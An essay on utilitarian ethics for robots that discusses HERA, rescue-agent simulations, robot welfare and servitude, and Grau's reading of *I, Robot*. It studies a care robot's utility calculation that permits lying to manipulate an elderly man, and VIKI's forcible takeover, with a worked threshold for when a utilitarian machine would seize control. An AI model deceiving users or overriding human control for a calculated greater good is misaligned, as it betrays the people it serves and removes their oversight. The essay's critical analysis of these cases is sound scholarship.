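Winfield's robot could not give reasons for its choices, but IMMANUEL, a robotic head and upper body built by a team in Germany and Denmark, could. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes its software, HERA. A designer lists the possible actions, what each one causes and what the robot intends by it, then gives each consequence a whole-number utility. The program checks the actions against several ethical principles. Under the utilitarian principle, an action is permissible only if no alternative has a higher total utility.

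In one of their examples, a care robot is trying to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails, which is a lie, and he starts exercising and becomes healthy. A false belief is worth −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. Lying therefore scores 5 − 1 = 4 and not lying scores −5, so the utilitarian principle permits only the lie. HERA's other principles give different answers:

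- The principle of double effect allows harm as a side effect but never as a means. It forbids the lie, because the false belief is what gets Mr Smith to exercise.
- The Pareto principle rules out an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. It permits both options, because lying is better for his health and worse for the truth of his beliefs.

The utilitarian verdict is hard to change by adjusting the numbers. A false belief would have to score below −10, twice as bad as poor health, for honesty to have the higher utility. The model also assumes the lie is certain to work. If it worked with probability p, its expected utility would be 5p − 5(1 − p) − 1 = 10p − 6, which is above −5 whenever p is more than 0.1. A robot with these values would therefore lie whenever it had more than a 10% chance of success. The model leaves out what happens if Mr Smith discovers the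 lie. It counts only his welfare, and assigns no utility to the robot being sent to the junkyard.

The designers chose these utilities, but Lindner and colleagues also show how a robot could learn what people value. In a deliberately absurd example, the robot doesn't know whether people approve of its baking a cake or killing three people. Baking the cake is worth either +1 or −1, killing the people is worth either +3 or −3, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. The robot assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something good as something bad or neutral, and four times as likely to criticise something bad as something good or neutral.

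When the robot sees somebody praise a cake, the probability that cake is good rises from 50% to 80%. But the probability that baking is the right action under the utilitarian principle stays at 50%, because killing, if good, would still be better than baking. That probability rises to 80% only when somebody condemns a killing. A robot that maximises utility has to learn about the alternatives as well as the action it is considering, but people rarely say that they disapprove of killing.

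Lindner and colleagues tested the program by running it on the lie and two standard dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. They also had people discuss moral dilemmas with IMMANUEL, and report that some found the robot useful for thinking about their own views. None of this required the robot to look after anyone. The researchers acknowledge that designers still have to write each model by hand, and that the models do not represent separate people. Five deaths are scored as −5, and the program cannot determine whether a person who is harmed also receives compensation.

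### The same rule as a penalty and as a ban

The choice between penalties and limits, which affected the mopping robot, also came up in a simulated warehouse. In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) programmed a robot in Soar to patrol the edge of a grid room under one norm, that it should not enter a square occupied by a person. The utilitarian version adds a penalty to any route that enters such a square. In the deontological version, which is based on duties and prohibitions, the robot never considers such a move.

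In their simplest illustration, walking round a person scores 4, walking through scores 2 plus the penalty, and the robot takes the option with the lower score. With a penalty of 1 it walks through, and with a penalty of 3 it goes round. They then tried the robot on an easy layout, where a short detour avoids people, and on a hard one, where the detour is long and the patrol has a time limit. The last column of the table gives the number of processing steps Soar needed.

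| Layout | Treatment of the norm | Avoids people? | Completes patrol? | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | ban | yes | yes | 5,055 |
| Easy | penalty of 2 | no | yes | 587 |
| Easy | penalty of 9 | yes | yes | 5,915 |
| Hard | ban | yes, by not moving | no | 3,639 |
| Hard | penalty of 5 | no | yes | 1,448 |
| Hard | penalty of 9 | no | yes | 14,654 |

A penalty of 2 was too low to change the route, even though the robot could have avoided people with little loss. The ban stopped the patrol altogether in the hard layout. In the easy layout, it led to the same result as the penalty of 9 with about 15% fewer computational steps. That fits Stenseke's point that checking a rule is quicker than comparing consequences.

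Jones and Wray fixed both versions by adding a second stage of reasoning. If the robot with the ban finds no workable route, it may disturb one person, which lets it complete the hard patrol in 3,913 steps. If the robot with the low penalty has moves to spare, it plans again with a penalty of 5 and avoids people in the easy layout.

The user of the program sets the penalty, which is the same for every person on the grid. The only part of people's welfare in the sum is the nuisance of having a robot in the way. The sum also includes the robot's moves, but as a measure of time, not of anything good or bad for the robot. Jones and Wray admit that the right penalty for breaking a norm isn't easy to find, and suggest that a robot without a good estimate might use the ban by default.

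### Search and rescue, 2026

A larger comparison followed in September 2026. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five victims, a safe haven and five hazard zones. The user assigns it one victim to rescue. It can carry two people at a time, and it has to reach each victim within 45 units of time. The researchers ran five versions of the agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios:

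- The "amoral" agent goes straight to the assigned victim.
- The utilitarian agent also picks up others on the way if that raises its utility score.
- The deontic agent follows the assignment but keeps out of hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent picks up others and keeps out of hazard zones.
- The "dutiful" agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and makes at most one.

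The utility score is

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time.

The researchers chose the weights, and all five victims count equally. The vehicle's own exposure to hazards and the time it uses also lower the score, so the score doesn't measure only the victims' welfare.

The agent decides whether to make a detour by comparing its present score with the score it would have just after picking up the extra victim. If that victim is four squares away over safe ground, the detour gains 50 points and loses 4. Almost any victim within the five-square search radius is therefore worth a detour. But the comparison leaves out anything that happens after the pickup, such as the loss of 100 points if the delay means that the assigned victim dies ten moves later.

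The researchers ran the scenarios twice. In one run, a hazard square took no longer to cross than any other, and the agents completed the assigned rescue at these rates:

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% |

The amoral agent's perfect result follows from the set-up, because no square is more than 38 moves from any other and the deadline is 45 moves. The deontic agent missed almost one assigned rescue in five because it kept out of hazard zones.

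In the other run, each hazard square took six units of time instead of one. The amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic agent reached 81.3% and the dutiful agent 81.2%, because their longer routes were often faster. The utilitarian agent had the lowest success rate, the most moves into hazard zones and the longest missions of the five, but it still rescued substantially more people than the amoral agent.

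A utilitarian could argue that the total number of people rescued is a fairer measure than the rate of assigned rescues, because if everybody's life counts equally, it is no worse to save a different victim from the one the user named. But the dutiful agent also had the highest average total when hazards caused delays. When they did not, it rescued 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent.

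Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute the dutiful agent's success to its commitment to the assigned victim. But before each detour, the agent also checks whether it can still reach that victim in time, so it looks further ahead than the utilitarian agent, whose calculation stops at the pickup. A utilitarian agent that calculated to the end of the mission would count the later death and might decline many of the same detours. The researchers did not test such an agent, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the commitment and how much from looking further ahead.

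## Should a robot count everyone equally and itself for nothing?

In the rescue simulation, the score fell whenever the vehicle passed through a hazard, so the researchers had to decide how much the vehicle's exposure matters compared with a person's life. Anyone who programs a robot to maximise welfare has to decide whose welfare to count and how much weight to give each.

Gips gave the general form in 1991. A robot that judges actions by their results takes the action with the highest value of

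Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ measures the pleasure, happiness or other good that person i gets from the result, and wᵢ is the weight on that person's good. He described several ways to choose the weights:

- The ethical egoist has a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else.
- The ethical altruist has 0 for itself and a positive weight for everyone else.
- The universalist has the same weight for everyone, itself included. This is the utilitarian's choice.

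Suppose a person's hearing aid has fallen behind a hot boiler and the robot can reach in for it. Having it back is worth +5 to the person, and the heat is worth −8 to the robot. Leaving it there scores 0.

| Weighting | Person | Robot | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0 × 5 = 0 | 1 × (−8) = −8 | −8 | refuse |
| Altruist | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0 × (−8) = 0 | +5 | fetch it |
| Universalist | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × (−8) = −8 | −3 | refuse |

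An altruist robot that did this every day for a week would record a gain of 35, even though the combined welfare of the two would have fallen by 21. If the heat lowered the robot's welfare by only 2, the universalist would fetch the hearing aid too, and the egoist would still refuse.

Gips also mentioned weights that favour people who are badly off, to answer the complaint that utilitarianism can be unjust. Other weights could favour people one knows, and he asked whether his readers would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country. Under the formula, anyone who refuses gives the relative at least twice a stranger's weight. He left open who should be included in the sum, and his list of cases to consider includes women, foreigners, people in terminal comas, whales and robots.

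### No welfare, or welfare that the robot ignores?

A robot adds nothing to the total in its own calculation if it has no welfare, which makes its p zero, or if it has welfare but its designer sets its w to zero. The total is the same in both cases, but standard utilitarianism allows only the first, because it counts everyone who can be better or worse off. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) explain that, for a simple utilitarian, an AI system matters to the extent that it can feel pleasure or suffer, and one that felt both as humans do would matter as much as a human.

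A robot without welfare can still have reasons to look after itself. In the boiler case, the robot would no longer suffer the loss of 8 itself, but the heat would still damage its hand. If repairing the hand leaves its owner 8 worse off, the total is still −3 and the robot leaves the hearing aid alone.

Charging works the same way. In Scientific American, the Andersons imagine a care robot called EthEl, who returns to her charging corner when her batteries run low because she is neglecting a "duty to herself". A utilitarian robot would need no such duty. If one more errand worth 2 would flatten the battery for the rest of the day, and an hour of charging would allow five such errands, the robot charges first.

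Giving no weight to the welfare of a robot that can suffer departs from utilitarianism, but common sense offers the idea some support. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote described what he called self-other asymmetry. Under ordinary morality, people may give up a large good of their own for a smaller good of someone else's, but they may not impose the same trade on a third person. A woman who spends her Sunday driving a neighbour to a shop he could have reached by bus has been generous, even if the day was worth more to her than the lift was to him, but she would have been wrong to volunteer her brother for it. Strict utilitarianism rejects this distinction, because it holds that a sacrifice that lowers total welfare is wrong whoever bears it.

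In 1993 Theodore Sider proposed a version of utilitarianism that allows for it, on which an act is wrong if and only if some alternative would be better both for other people and in total. In the boiler case, fetching the hearing aid is better for others (5 against 0), but leaving it is better in total (0 against −3). Neither option is better on both counts, so the robot may do either. If the heat cost the robot only 2, fetching would be better on both counts and the robot would have to do it.

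The altruist weighting goes further than this, since a robot with a weight of 0 must make the sacrifice every time. Slote's permission also seems to depend on the loss being the agent's own to accept, and a robot whose designer fixed its weights before switching it on hasn't accepted any loss. The robot's weight of 0 doesn't bind anyone else either, so a utilitarian owner would count its loss of 8 and wouldn't send it behind the boiler, even though the robot would go.

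Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, imagines seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror, each of whom deserves respect, and then realising that one of them is himself. He thinks it would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone deserves no respect.

Counting the robot equally has awkward results too. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, imagining a being that gets a hundred times as much pleasure from a cookie as a human does. A universalist robot like this, sent to deliver a plate of cookies, would be right by its own theory to eat them all.

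Uncertainty about which robots are conscious makes this worse. In their 2020 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a fire in which a rescuer could save either five humans or six robots that may or may not be conscious. A rescuer that maximises the expected number of conscious beings saved chooses the robots only if they are more than 5/6, or about 83%, likely to be conscious. With 600 robots, the threshold drops to about 0.83%, so the rescuer might let five people die for machines that almost certainly feel nothing. They advise against building AI systems whose moral status would be unclear.

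### The case for an impartial robot

Leave the robot's own share aside, and the question is whether it should count all the people around it equally. The argument that it should, put together from several writers, goes like this:

1. People favour themselves and those close to them.
2. This partiality is a moral fault.
3. Designers can build a machine without it.
4. The considerations that excuse people from strict impartiality do not apply to a machine.

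So a robot should be impartial.

Few would dispute that people are partial. The Andersons write in Scientific American that emotions often lead people to behave badly, and that favouring themselves and their "near and dear" makes people less than ideal judges. They think a machine could perceive people's emotions and include them in its calculations without having emotions of its own.

It is much less clear whether favouring one's family is a fault. In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Rini contrasts two traditions. Thinkers in the "Celestial" tradition, among whom she counts Plato, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, look for a moral standard outside human nature. Sidgwick wanted people to justify their actions "from the point of view of the universe". Peter Singer, a present-day utilitarian, says that no objective reason makes one's own child more important than any other, and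 that people feel otherwise because the feeling helped their ancestors' offspring survive. On the "Organic" view of Aristotle, David Hume and Bernard Williams, morality concerns how humans should live given the nature they have. On this view, people should still reflect on that nature and remove what they cannot justify, such as valuing men above women, but a parent's love is not a mistake that needs correcting.

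But the Organic view doesn't settle what robots should do. If morality depends on the agent's nature, partiality could be right for parents and pointless for a machine without children. A defender of impartial robots could therefore drop the claim that human partiality is a fault and argue instead that robots should be impartial because they differ from people.

Rini tests the Celestial view with a scene set in 2026. A public self-driving car is taking the reader's two children to school when three other children appear on a slippery road. It can hit them or swerve into a flooded ditch, where its passengers will almost certainly drown. An impartial car swerves, because two deaths are fewer than three. A car programmed to value each passenger's life at more than 1.5 times a stranger's would drive on.

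Rini doubts that people would let robots become morally much better than humans. Experts thought that a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 might be a blunder, and learned otherwise because the program went on to win. Moral choices have no final result that could settle the matter in this way. If a robot's choices drifted away from what people recognise as decent, they could not tell whether it had improved or gone badly wrong, and would probably switch it off. This is a strong objection to letting a robot work out its own ethics. It is weaker against a robot like the Utilibot, since anyone with access to the program could read the weights, though the parent in Rini's example might still reject them.

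Rini also reports that Singer doesn't want parents to stop favouring their own children. If everyone tried to care for all children equally, some children would get no care. This is a problem of coordination, and a thousand robots could make the same mistake if they all went to the neediest child in town. But they could share a list of who was going where, which parents cannot easily do.

Leaving partiality out of a robot is also harder than it looks. Rini points out that machines do not share our evolutionary history and could start afresh. Yet the language model in a robot such as NEO has learned from human writing, which is full of people putting their families first. In a planner like the Wellnet, the designer can weight everyone equally, but the robot still has to estimate each person's welfare, and its estimates can favour some people over others. Suppose Ann complains loudly and Ben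 says little, so the robot estimates that its help would give Ann a gain of 6 and Ben a gain of 2, when the real figures are 4 and 5. Even with equal weights, it helps Ann, although Ben would gain more.

### Does a robot have a life of its own to set aside?

The best-known excuse for human partiality is the integrity objection, which Bernard Williams and others raised against utilitarianism. Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. He thought the man's reason should simply be that she is his wife, and that if he also has to check that morality allows him to prefer her in such cases, he has had "one thought too many". Michael Stocker complained that utilitarianism splits a person's motives from the reasons meant to justify the action. Susan Wolf described a "moral saint", someone whose every act serves morality, and argued that such a person would hardly have a life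 or a self.

Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, groups these complaints together. People build their lives around projects and commitments, such as a marriage or a piece of work, and utilitarianism requires them to set any of these aside whenever doing so would increase total welfare.

Cloos's distinction between a standard of rightness and a method of deciding doesn't help much here. A utilitarian can tell the husband to save his wife without calculating, because the world goes better when husbands do. But Grau notes that the husband's right to put her first still depends on whether doing so increases total welfare, and it might not.

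Grau thinks the objection probably does not apply to robots. He argues that it applies only to an agent with commitments that impartial morality could override, and a robot's designers can largely decide whether it has any. A robot that stops mopping a floor to help a visitor who has fallen has not given up an ambition or let down somebody it loves. Gips had already reached a similar view on practical grounds, writing that robots could be the moral saints that people cannot be.

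Grau adds that the feature that matters is an "existential" self, one that can ask whether its life is meaningful. Consciousness and autonomy are necessary for such a self but may not be enough, and a great ape might have a good deal of individuality without it. If designers gave a robot such a self and then made it subordinate its projects to a utilitarian calculation, they might wrong it, particularly if a robot without one could do the work as well. Grau therefore objects to Gips's wish for "magnificent" robots that are more than slaves. People can make a machine to serve them without wronging it if it has no sentience, autonomy or such self, and they choose whether to add any of these.

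That condition is easy to meet for a robot that mops but may be harder for a companion. Cloos wanted the second Utilibot to listen while its user talked through a problem, and the third to aim at something close to happiness. A lonely user may want a companion that cares about them in particular, and a designer who tried to build one would be adding the sort of commitment that Grau wants to leave out.

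Grau's argument also covers only the agent's side. Williams mentioned that the man's wife might have hoped to be his whole reason for saving her, and she could feel slighted if he had first calculated which rescue would do the most good. A robot's owner could feel the same, whatever the robot lacks. Grau does not conclude that robots should treat people as utilitarians would, because his remaining objections concern the people affected by the robot's actions.

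### How should robots treat one another?

Grau thinks utilitarianism may suit robots' dealings with each other. People object to sacrificing one person to benefit others because each person is a separate individual with their own life. But a robot might be conscious and still have no strong sense of itself as an individual. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, hordes of robots act as one unit, and only the robot Sonny asks what his life is for. Grau would treat robots like Sonny differently from the others, and machines that feel nothing differently from both.

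| Robot | What Grau suggests |
|---|---|
| Feels nothing | Maximise good results overall; the robot has no welfare to include |
| Conscious, but without individual identity | Count its welfare, and allow its sacrifice for a greater total |
| Conscious, with individual identity | Respect it as an individual, and do not sacrifice it for the total |

He compares the middle case with a position Nozick discussed, that people may use an animal only if the total benefit exceeds the animal's loss. Animals can't do the calculation, but conscious robots might do it better than people, so he would program them to apply the same rule to one another. Suppose one of five such robots can stop a chemical leak by blocking the pipe with its body. It would lose 40, and each of the other four would be spared a loss of 15. The total would rise by 20, so the robot should block the pipe, and the others may push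 it there.

In this scheme a robot is a universalist, meaning it counts itself as much as it counts any other robot. Altruist robots, which count themselves for nothing, would do worse. If two of them reach a charger together, each gives its own charge a value of 0 and the other's a positive value, so each stands back and neither charges. Two universalists would be indifferent about who went first, and a coin toss would settle it.

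Grau concedes some weak points. He offers possible signs of individual identity, such as self-awareness and the capacity for free choice, but no test. A designer who put a robot in the wrong row of the table could permit something close to murder. He also cites the philosopher Frances Kamm, who thinks it wrong to make even a lower animal suffer greatly so that many others suffer slightly less. Adding up welfare would allow this, because if one robot loses 50 so that a hundred others each gain 1, the total rises by 50.

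In their 2015 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza take up Grau's idea because designers could probably copy AI systems, and a being that can be duplicated might have a weaker sense of the boundary between itself and others. They are unsure what follows from this. They also imagine a being that splits into a million copies, collects one cookie per copy from the state, and merges again two days later with a million cookies. Counting everyone equally requires an agreed way to count individuals. If ten copies of a conscious care robot lived with two elderly people, an impartial sum could favour the robots over the people they care for.

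### Willing servants

A designer could also count the robot's own welfare and make the robot enjoy serving. In the boiler case, suppose that helping gives the robot 10 units of joy. It still loses 8 to the heat, so it gains 2, and adding the person's 5 brings the total to +7. The egoist, the altruist and the universalist now all fetch the hearing aid. Anyone who can choose what a robot enjoys can get almost any decision out of the formula without changing the weights.

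Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends robots of this sort, even robots with minds as capable as ours. He has in mind a robot designed from the start to want to do laundry, which takes intense pleasure in the look and smell of clean clothes. He compares it to the retriever, which breeders gave a love of fetching, and nobody thinks that throwing a retriever a stick is cruel. He does not defend slavery, which he takes to mean forcing someone to work against their will, and he condemns altering the desires of a person who already exists.

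Critics usually reply that it would then be acceptable to engineer humans who love drudgery, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen argues that each of the main ethical theories either fails to explain what is wrong with engineering such humans or explains it in a way that does not apply to robots.

- For a follower of Kant, a laundry robot either can choose its own ends or it can't. If it can, stopping it from doing laundry would be the wrong. If it can't, using it is like using a washing machine.
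- For an Aristotelian, humans have a natural way to flourish that engineering would take from them. Robots have no nature except the one their makers provide.
- For a follower of Mill, a life of laundry offers lower pleasures than a life of friendship and art. But the laundry robot does not replace a philosopher who would otherwise have existed. Its makers add a contented life to the world, and it is hard to see how that makes the world worse.

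Petersen, a utilitarian, admits that the last step creates a problem. If adding a contented but limited life is always permissible, it is hard to reject what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people living very well. Petersen thinks nobody has solved this problem and that the opposite answer is no easier to accept.

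His conditions would change how robots are sold. He is strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of, and he suggests that customers might commission a robot's creation as they now pay an obstetrician. A robot that loved doing laundry but reasoned its way to a different view would be free to leave. He also wants a wide margin for error, because people would have strong incentives to believe whatever suited them.

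Schwitzgebel and Garza reject this defence in their 2020 paper. They imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler with a human-like mind who would gladly die to remove a 1% chance of his owner's death, or burn off his legs to make the owner smile. On average, a hundred such butlers would die for each owner they saved, which is a bad trade if a butler's life is worth as much as an owner's. Gips's altruist robot would make the same trade, because it multiplies any loss of its own by 0. Unlike Jeeves, though, it cares about everybody else and not only its owner.

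They say that Jeeves lacks self-respect, and that the people who designed him to misjudge his own worth are at fault. Their case does not rest on total welfare. In their view, an AI system that deserves the same consideration as a human should properly appreciate its own value.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also ask that robots with minds like ours have the chance to consider other values. They give the example of two conscious spacecraft that fly joyfully into the Sun for science. One has wanted to do so since its makers switched it on. The other grew up among robot parents and teachers, considered other lives, and chose this one. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second owns its choice more fully. A robot with a mind like ours and a fixed utilitarian program would fall short of this standard even if utilitarianism were true, because it would have had no chance to consider anything else.

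Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating AI servants would impair their autonomy even if they were happy, free to leave, never did wrong and had wanted to serve since they came into existence. Their desires would be copies of someone else's, like those of the wife in the philosopher Thomas Hill's example, who wears, cooks and arranges whatever pleases her husband. Their makers would also have created them to be of use. In a note, Bales extends the point to AI systems that want to promote the good, calling them "mere hammers in the hands of morality". That would include Gips's saints, provided they have moral status. Bales assumes that autonomy depends on a person's relations with others and on how their desires arose, and he acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial. He claims only that servitude is a reason against creating such beings, which a large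 enough benefit might outweigh.

More facts about robots would not settle this disagreement. Schwitzgebel accepts that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted AI servants, and says he and the utilitarian will have to disagree. Someone who thinks only welfare matters has little reason to object to Robo-Jeeves's contentment, but should object to his dying to avert a 1% risk.

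Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, would avoid the problem. She holds that people own robots completely and determine their goals, and that nobody should describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do. She argues that treating robots as human dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) give an example that illustrates the danger. ASIMO, a small humanoid robot, falls overboard along with a human stranger and cries convincingly for help, and a passenger saves the robot while the stranger drowns.

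These writers mostly give the same advice about household robots, but for different reasons. Bryson wants a tool, Grau wants a machine without a self, and Schwitzgebel and Garza want either a full person who is free to refuse or a machine that is clearly not a person. Petersen doesn't object to a tool either. A robot without welfare can count itself for nothing and still be a utilitarian.

### The owner and the stranger

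The Utilibot would not have counted everyone equally. Version 1.0 gives its user a weight of 1 and everybody else 0, just as an egoistic robot would count only itself. If the user is out and a visiting grandson is running through the kitchen, the planner has no reason to put off mopping, because a fall by the boy would not count in its calculation. A designer could fix this by making the robot count harm to anyone present while still working for the user's benefit.

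Version 3.0 adds a second person through game theory, but game theory by itself does not determine how much each person's welfare counts. Suppose two housemates can each play music loudly, which raises the player's welfare by 2 and lowers the other's by 3. Each is better off playing loudly whatever the other does, so game theory predicts that both will, and each ends up at −1. A utilitarian would want silence, because it gives a total of 0 instead of −2. The robot can predict what will happen if it does nothing, but to decide whether to step in, it still needs weights for the two housemates, and Cloos does not supply them.

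If a household robot gives people outside the home the same weight as its owner, the owner may lose the use of it. Suppose an hour of its housework is worth 2 units of welfare to the owner, and an hour of its help is worth 20 to a neighbour who lives alone and has just come home from hospital. An impartial robot would help the neighbour hour after hour, and once the neighbour recovered, it would look for whoever needed it most. Gips's robots would not have had this problem, because a government or a philanthropist would have released them to help people in general. Cloos designed his for someone's home, where people expect to get what they paid for.

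Even a robot that counts everyone equally has reason to stay at home more often than the size of the benefits alone would suggest, because it knows its owner's medicines, habits and kitchen. If it succeeds nine times in ten with its owner and three times in ten with a stranger, a task worth 5 to the owner has an expected value of 4.5, while one worth 10 to the stranger has an expected value of only 3. The stranger's task would have to be worth more than 15 to justify leaving the owner.

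The total good also depends on how many robots are sold. Suppose a loyal robot does 10 units of good a day and an impartial one does 30. If 1,000 people would buy the loyal model and only 100 the impartial one, the loyal robots would do 10,000 units a day and the impartial ones 3,000. The impartial model would need at least 334 buyers to do more good than the loyal one. A manufacturer who wanted to maximise total welfare might therefore build loyal robots instead of impartial ones.

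Gips's weights for people one knows offer a compromise. If the owner's weight is 5 and a stranger's is 1, housework worth 2 to the owner scores 10. The robot would do the housework rather than meet a stranger's need worth 8, but would leave it to meet one worth 20. Small benefits to many strangers still add up, though. Clearing gravel from a pavement that forty people will use, at 0.3 each, scores 12, so the robot would do that instead of the housework.

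Limiting when the robot helps others may work better than giving its owner's welfare extra weight. The robot could work for its owner and leave only when someone nearby is in serious danger and the owner is safe. People expect much the same of a home nurse, who should stop for a road accident on the way to work but should not abandon a patient whenever someone across town is sicker.

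## Is it wrong for a robot to treat people by the sum of their welfare?

A robot can give everyone's welfare the right weight and still do something terrible to one person because doing so makes the total higher. Grau discusses this problem using two cases from the film *I, Robot*.

### The man and the girl

Del Spooner, the film's main character and a detective, hates robots because one saved him instead of a little girl. They were both drowning, and the robot could help only one of them. It went to Del because he had a 45% chance of being saved and the girl had 11%.

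If both lives count the same, the robot did what a utilitarian would do. To reverse the choice, the girl would need enough at stake to make up for her worse odds:

0.11 × girl's stake > 0.45 × Del's stake

Her stake would have to be more than about 4.1 times his (0.45 ÷ 0.11). If Del had 40 years left to live, she would need more than about 164 years.

Grau considers whether Del might think the robot miscalculated. A poker player will sometimes bet on a poor hand because the pot is large, and a small chance of saving the girl might likewise be worth taking. She has more years ahead of her, she is probably capable of more joy than a grumpy detective, and more people would mourn her. But it is hard to make these benefits large enough to justify the risk. If she would live 75 more years, each 50% happier than one of Del's, her survival would be worth 112.5 of his years. Sparing her family and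 friends their grief would have to be worth another 51, and more if anybody would grieve for Del. Grau calls this reading a bit of a stretch.

He thinks Del objects to the calculation itself. Del says that "11% is more than enough" and that a human being would have known it. Near the end of the film, Del orders the robot Sonny to save a woman he is attached to instead of helping him save everyone else. Both scenes suggest that a decent person saves the girl without calculating, and that a robot that calculates first is morally blind.

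Building this complaint into robots would lead to more deaths. In 100 such accidents, robots that always went to the girl would save about 11 people, and robots that followed the odds would save about 45. Robots that tossed a coin would give each person an equal chance of help and save about 28. Some people might still prefer the coin, but about 17 more people would die than if the robots followed the odds. The robot also doesn't use the girl, since her death does nothing for Del and the robot would have saved her too if it could. Grau isn't sure that Del's reaction makes good sense.

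### VIKI

In the main plot of the film, VIKI, the machine that controls the robots, applies Asimov's First Law to humanity as a whole, so it will harm some people to protect the rest. Because humans are on course to destroy themselves, it sends the robots to take control by force, and explains that "some humans must be sacrificed" and some freedoms given up.

Grau notes that the film gives no reason to think VIKI has miscalculated. The robots try to avoid deaths. They seem to injure some people who resist, but they don't kill anyone on screen during the takeover. Yet the audience is meant to cheer for Del. Grau asks whether it is obviously wrong for a machine that correctly predicts disaster to prevent it.

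A utilitarian machine could act like VIKI without being certain that humanity would destroy itself. Suppose robot rule lowers the welfare of everyone alive by a tenth and is sure to prevent self-destruction. Taking over then has the higher expected total welfare whenever the chance of self-destruction is above 10%. If the machine also counts ten future generations of the same size, who would live in freedom, the threshold drops to about 0.9%, because the same loss now protects eleven times as much welfare.

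VIKI's takeover is objectionable on two grounds. It is paternalistic, because it restrains people for their own good. Grau says in a footnote that paternalism offends largely because the people who practise it often don't have their subjects' best interests in mind. The robots also injure people who resist, in order to keep others safe. This harm would trouble many viewers even if VIKI were right about everything, and Grau bases his main argument on it.

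### The separateness of persons

The argument comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who published it in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Applied to robots, it goes like this:

1. Utilitarianism judges an action by the sum of everyone's gains and losses.
2. So it allows a loss to one person whenever the loss brings others a larger gain.
3. One person can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets both.
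4. Different people do not share a life, so nothing that others gain makes up for the loss to the person who bears it.
5. It is therefore unjust to make an innocent, unwilling person suffer merely because others will gain more.
6. It is just as unjust when a robot does it.

So a robot should not treat people as a utilitarian would.

Rawls thought that utilitarians had taken a sensible way of running one life and applied it to a whole society, as if everyone in it were a single person. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Suppose Ben does exercises that cause him 10 units of pain and later bring him 30 units of benefit, for a total of +20. If a robot instead takes 10 units from Ben to give Ann 30, the total is the same, so a robot that considers only the total cannot tell the two cases apart.

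Grau's example is a doctor who could save five people by killing a healthy but lonely and unhappy man and giving them his organs. Suppose each of the five would gain 30 good years, and the man has 40 years left, each worth half as much as one of theirs. The operation adds 150 good years and subtracts the equivalent of 20, a net gain of 130. The man's unhappiness makes him a better candidate because he has less to lose. Most people would call this murder and say that the man has a right not to be interfered with.

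A utilitarian can accept the first three steps and challenge the rest. If the doctor does nothing, five people die, and the healthy man's survival doesn't compensate them, so someone suffers an uncompensated loss whatever the doctor does. To show that the doctor should leave the man alone, a defender of rights must also claim that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering disputes this claim. It argues that nobody has a precise, general definition of the difference between killing and letting die, or between intended and merely foreseen harm, so a programmer can't build these distinctions into every kind of machine. It adds that victims don't care about them. People don't ask whether a thunderstorm has good intentions as long as it doesn't harm them, and the essay says they should think of a powerful machine the same way.

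The point about programming is too strong if it applies to every robot. Lindner and colleagues' program HERA follows a principle that allows harm as a side effect but never as a means, though only in cases its designers have described by hand. The point about victims is harder to answer, but people can care about more than their chance of being hurt. Someone killed in a thunderstorm was not chosen because their death would be useful. A patient may reasonably mind whether he dies of an illness or because a machine calculated that other people would benefit more from his kidneys.

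### Why a different robot would not help

Designers might avoid the integrity objection by building a robot with no commitments to set aside. They can't answer Rawls in the same way, because his objection concerns the people the robot acts on. However they design the robot, the healthy man still loses his life against his will.

Grau concludes that there are strong reasons to reject robots that act as utilitarians towards humans. He also thinks such a machine would be unsuitable as an ethical adviser on actions that affect other people. He still allows robots with no individual identity to act as utilitarians towards each other, because the fourth step of the argument doesn't apply to them.

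Designers could forbid the robot to violate anyone's rights, but it would then no longer be a pure utilitarian, so they would have accepted the objection. Such a robot could still maximise welfare whenever nobody's rights were at stake, for example when choosing a time to mop. How much Grau's conclusion rules out therefore depends on which rights people have, which he does not list, and on whether they consent, since he is concerned with unwilling people. If Ben has agreed to lend Ann his heater on cold nights, a robot that carries it to her room does not wrong him.

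The conclusion rests on what "most of us" think about cases like the doctor's. Grau offers no separate argument to convince somebody who would let the doctor operate.

### Is consequentialism the best fit for a machine?

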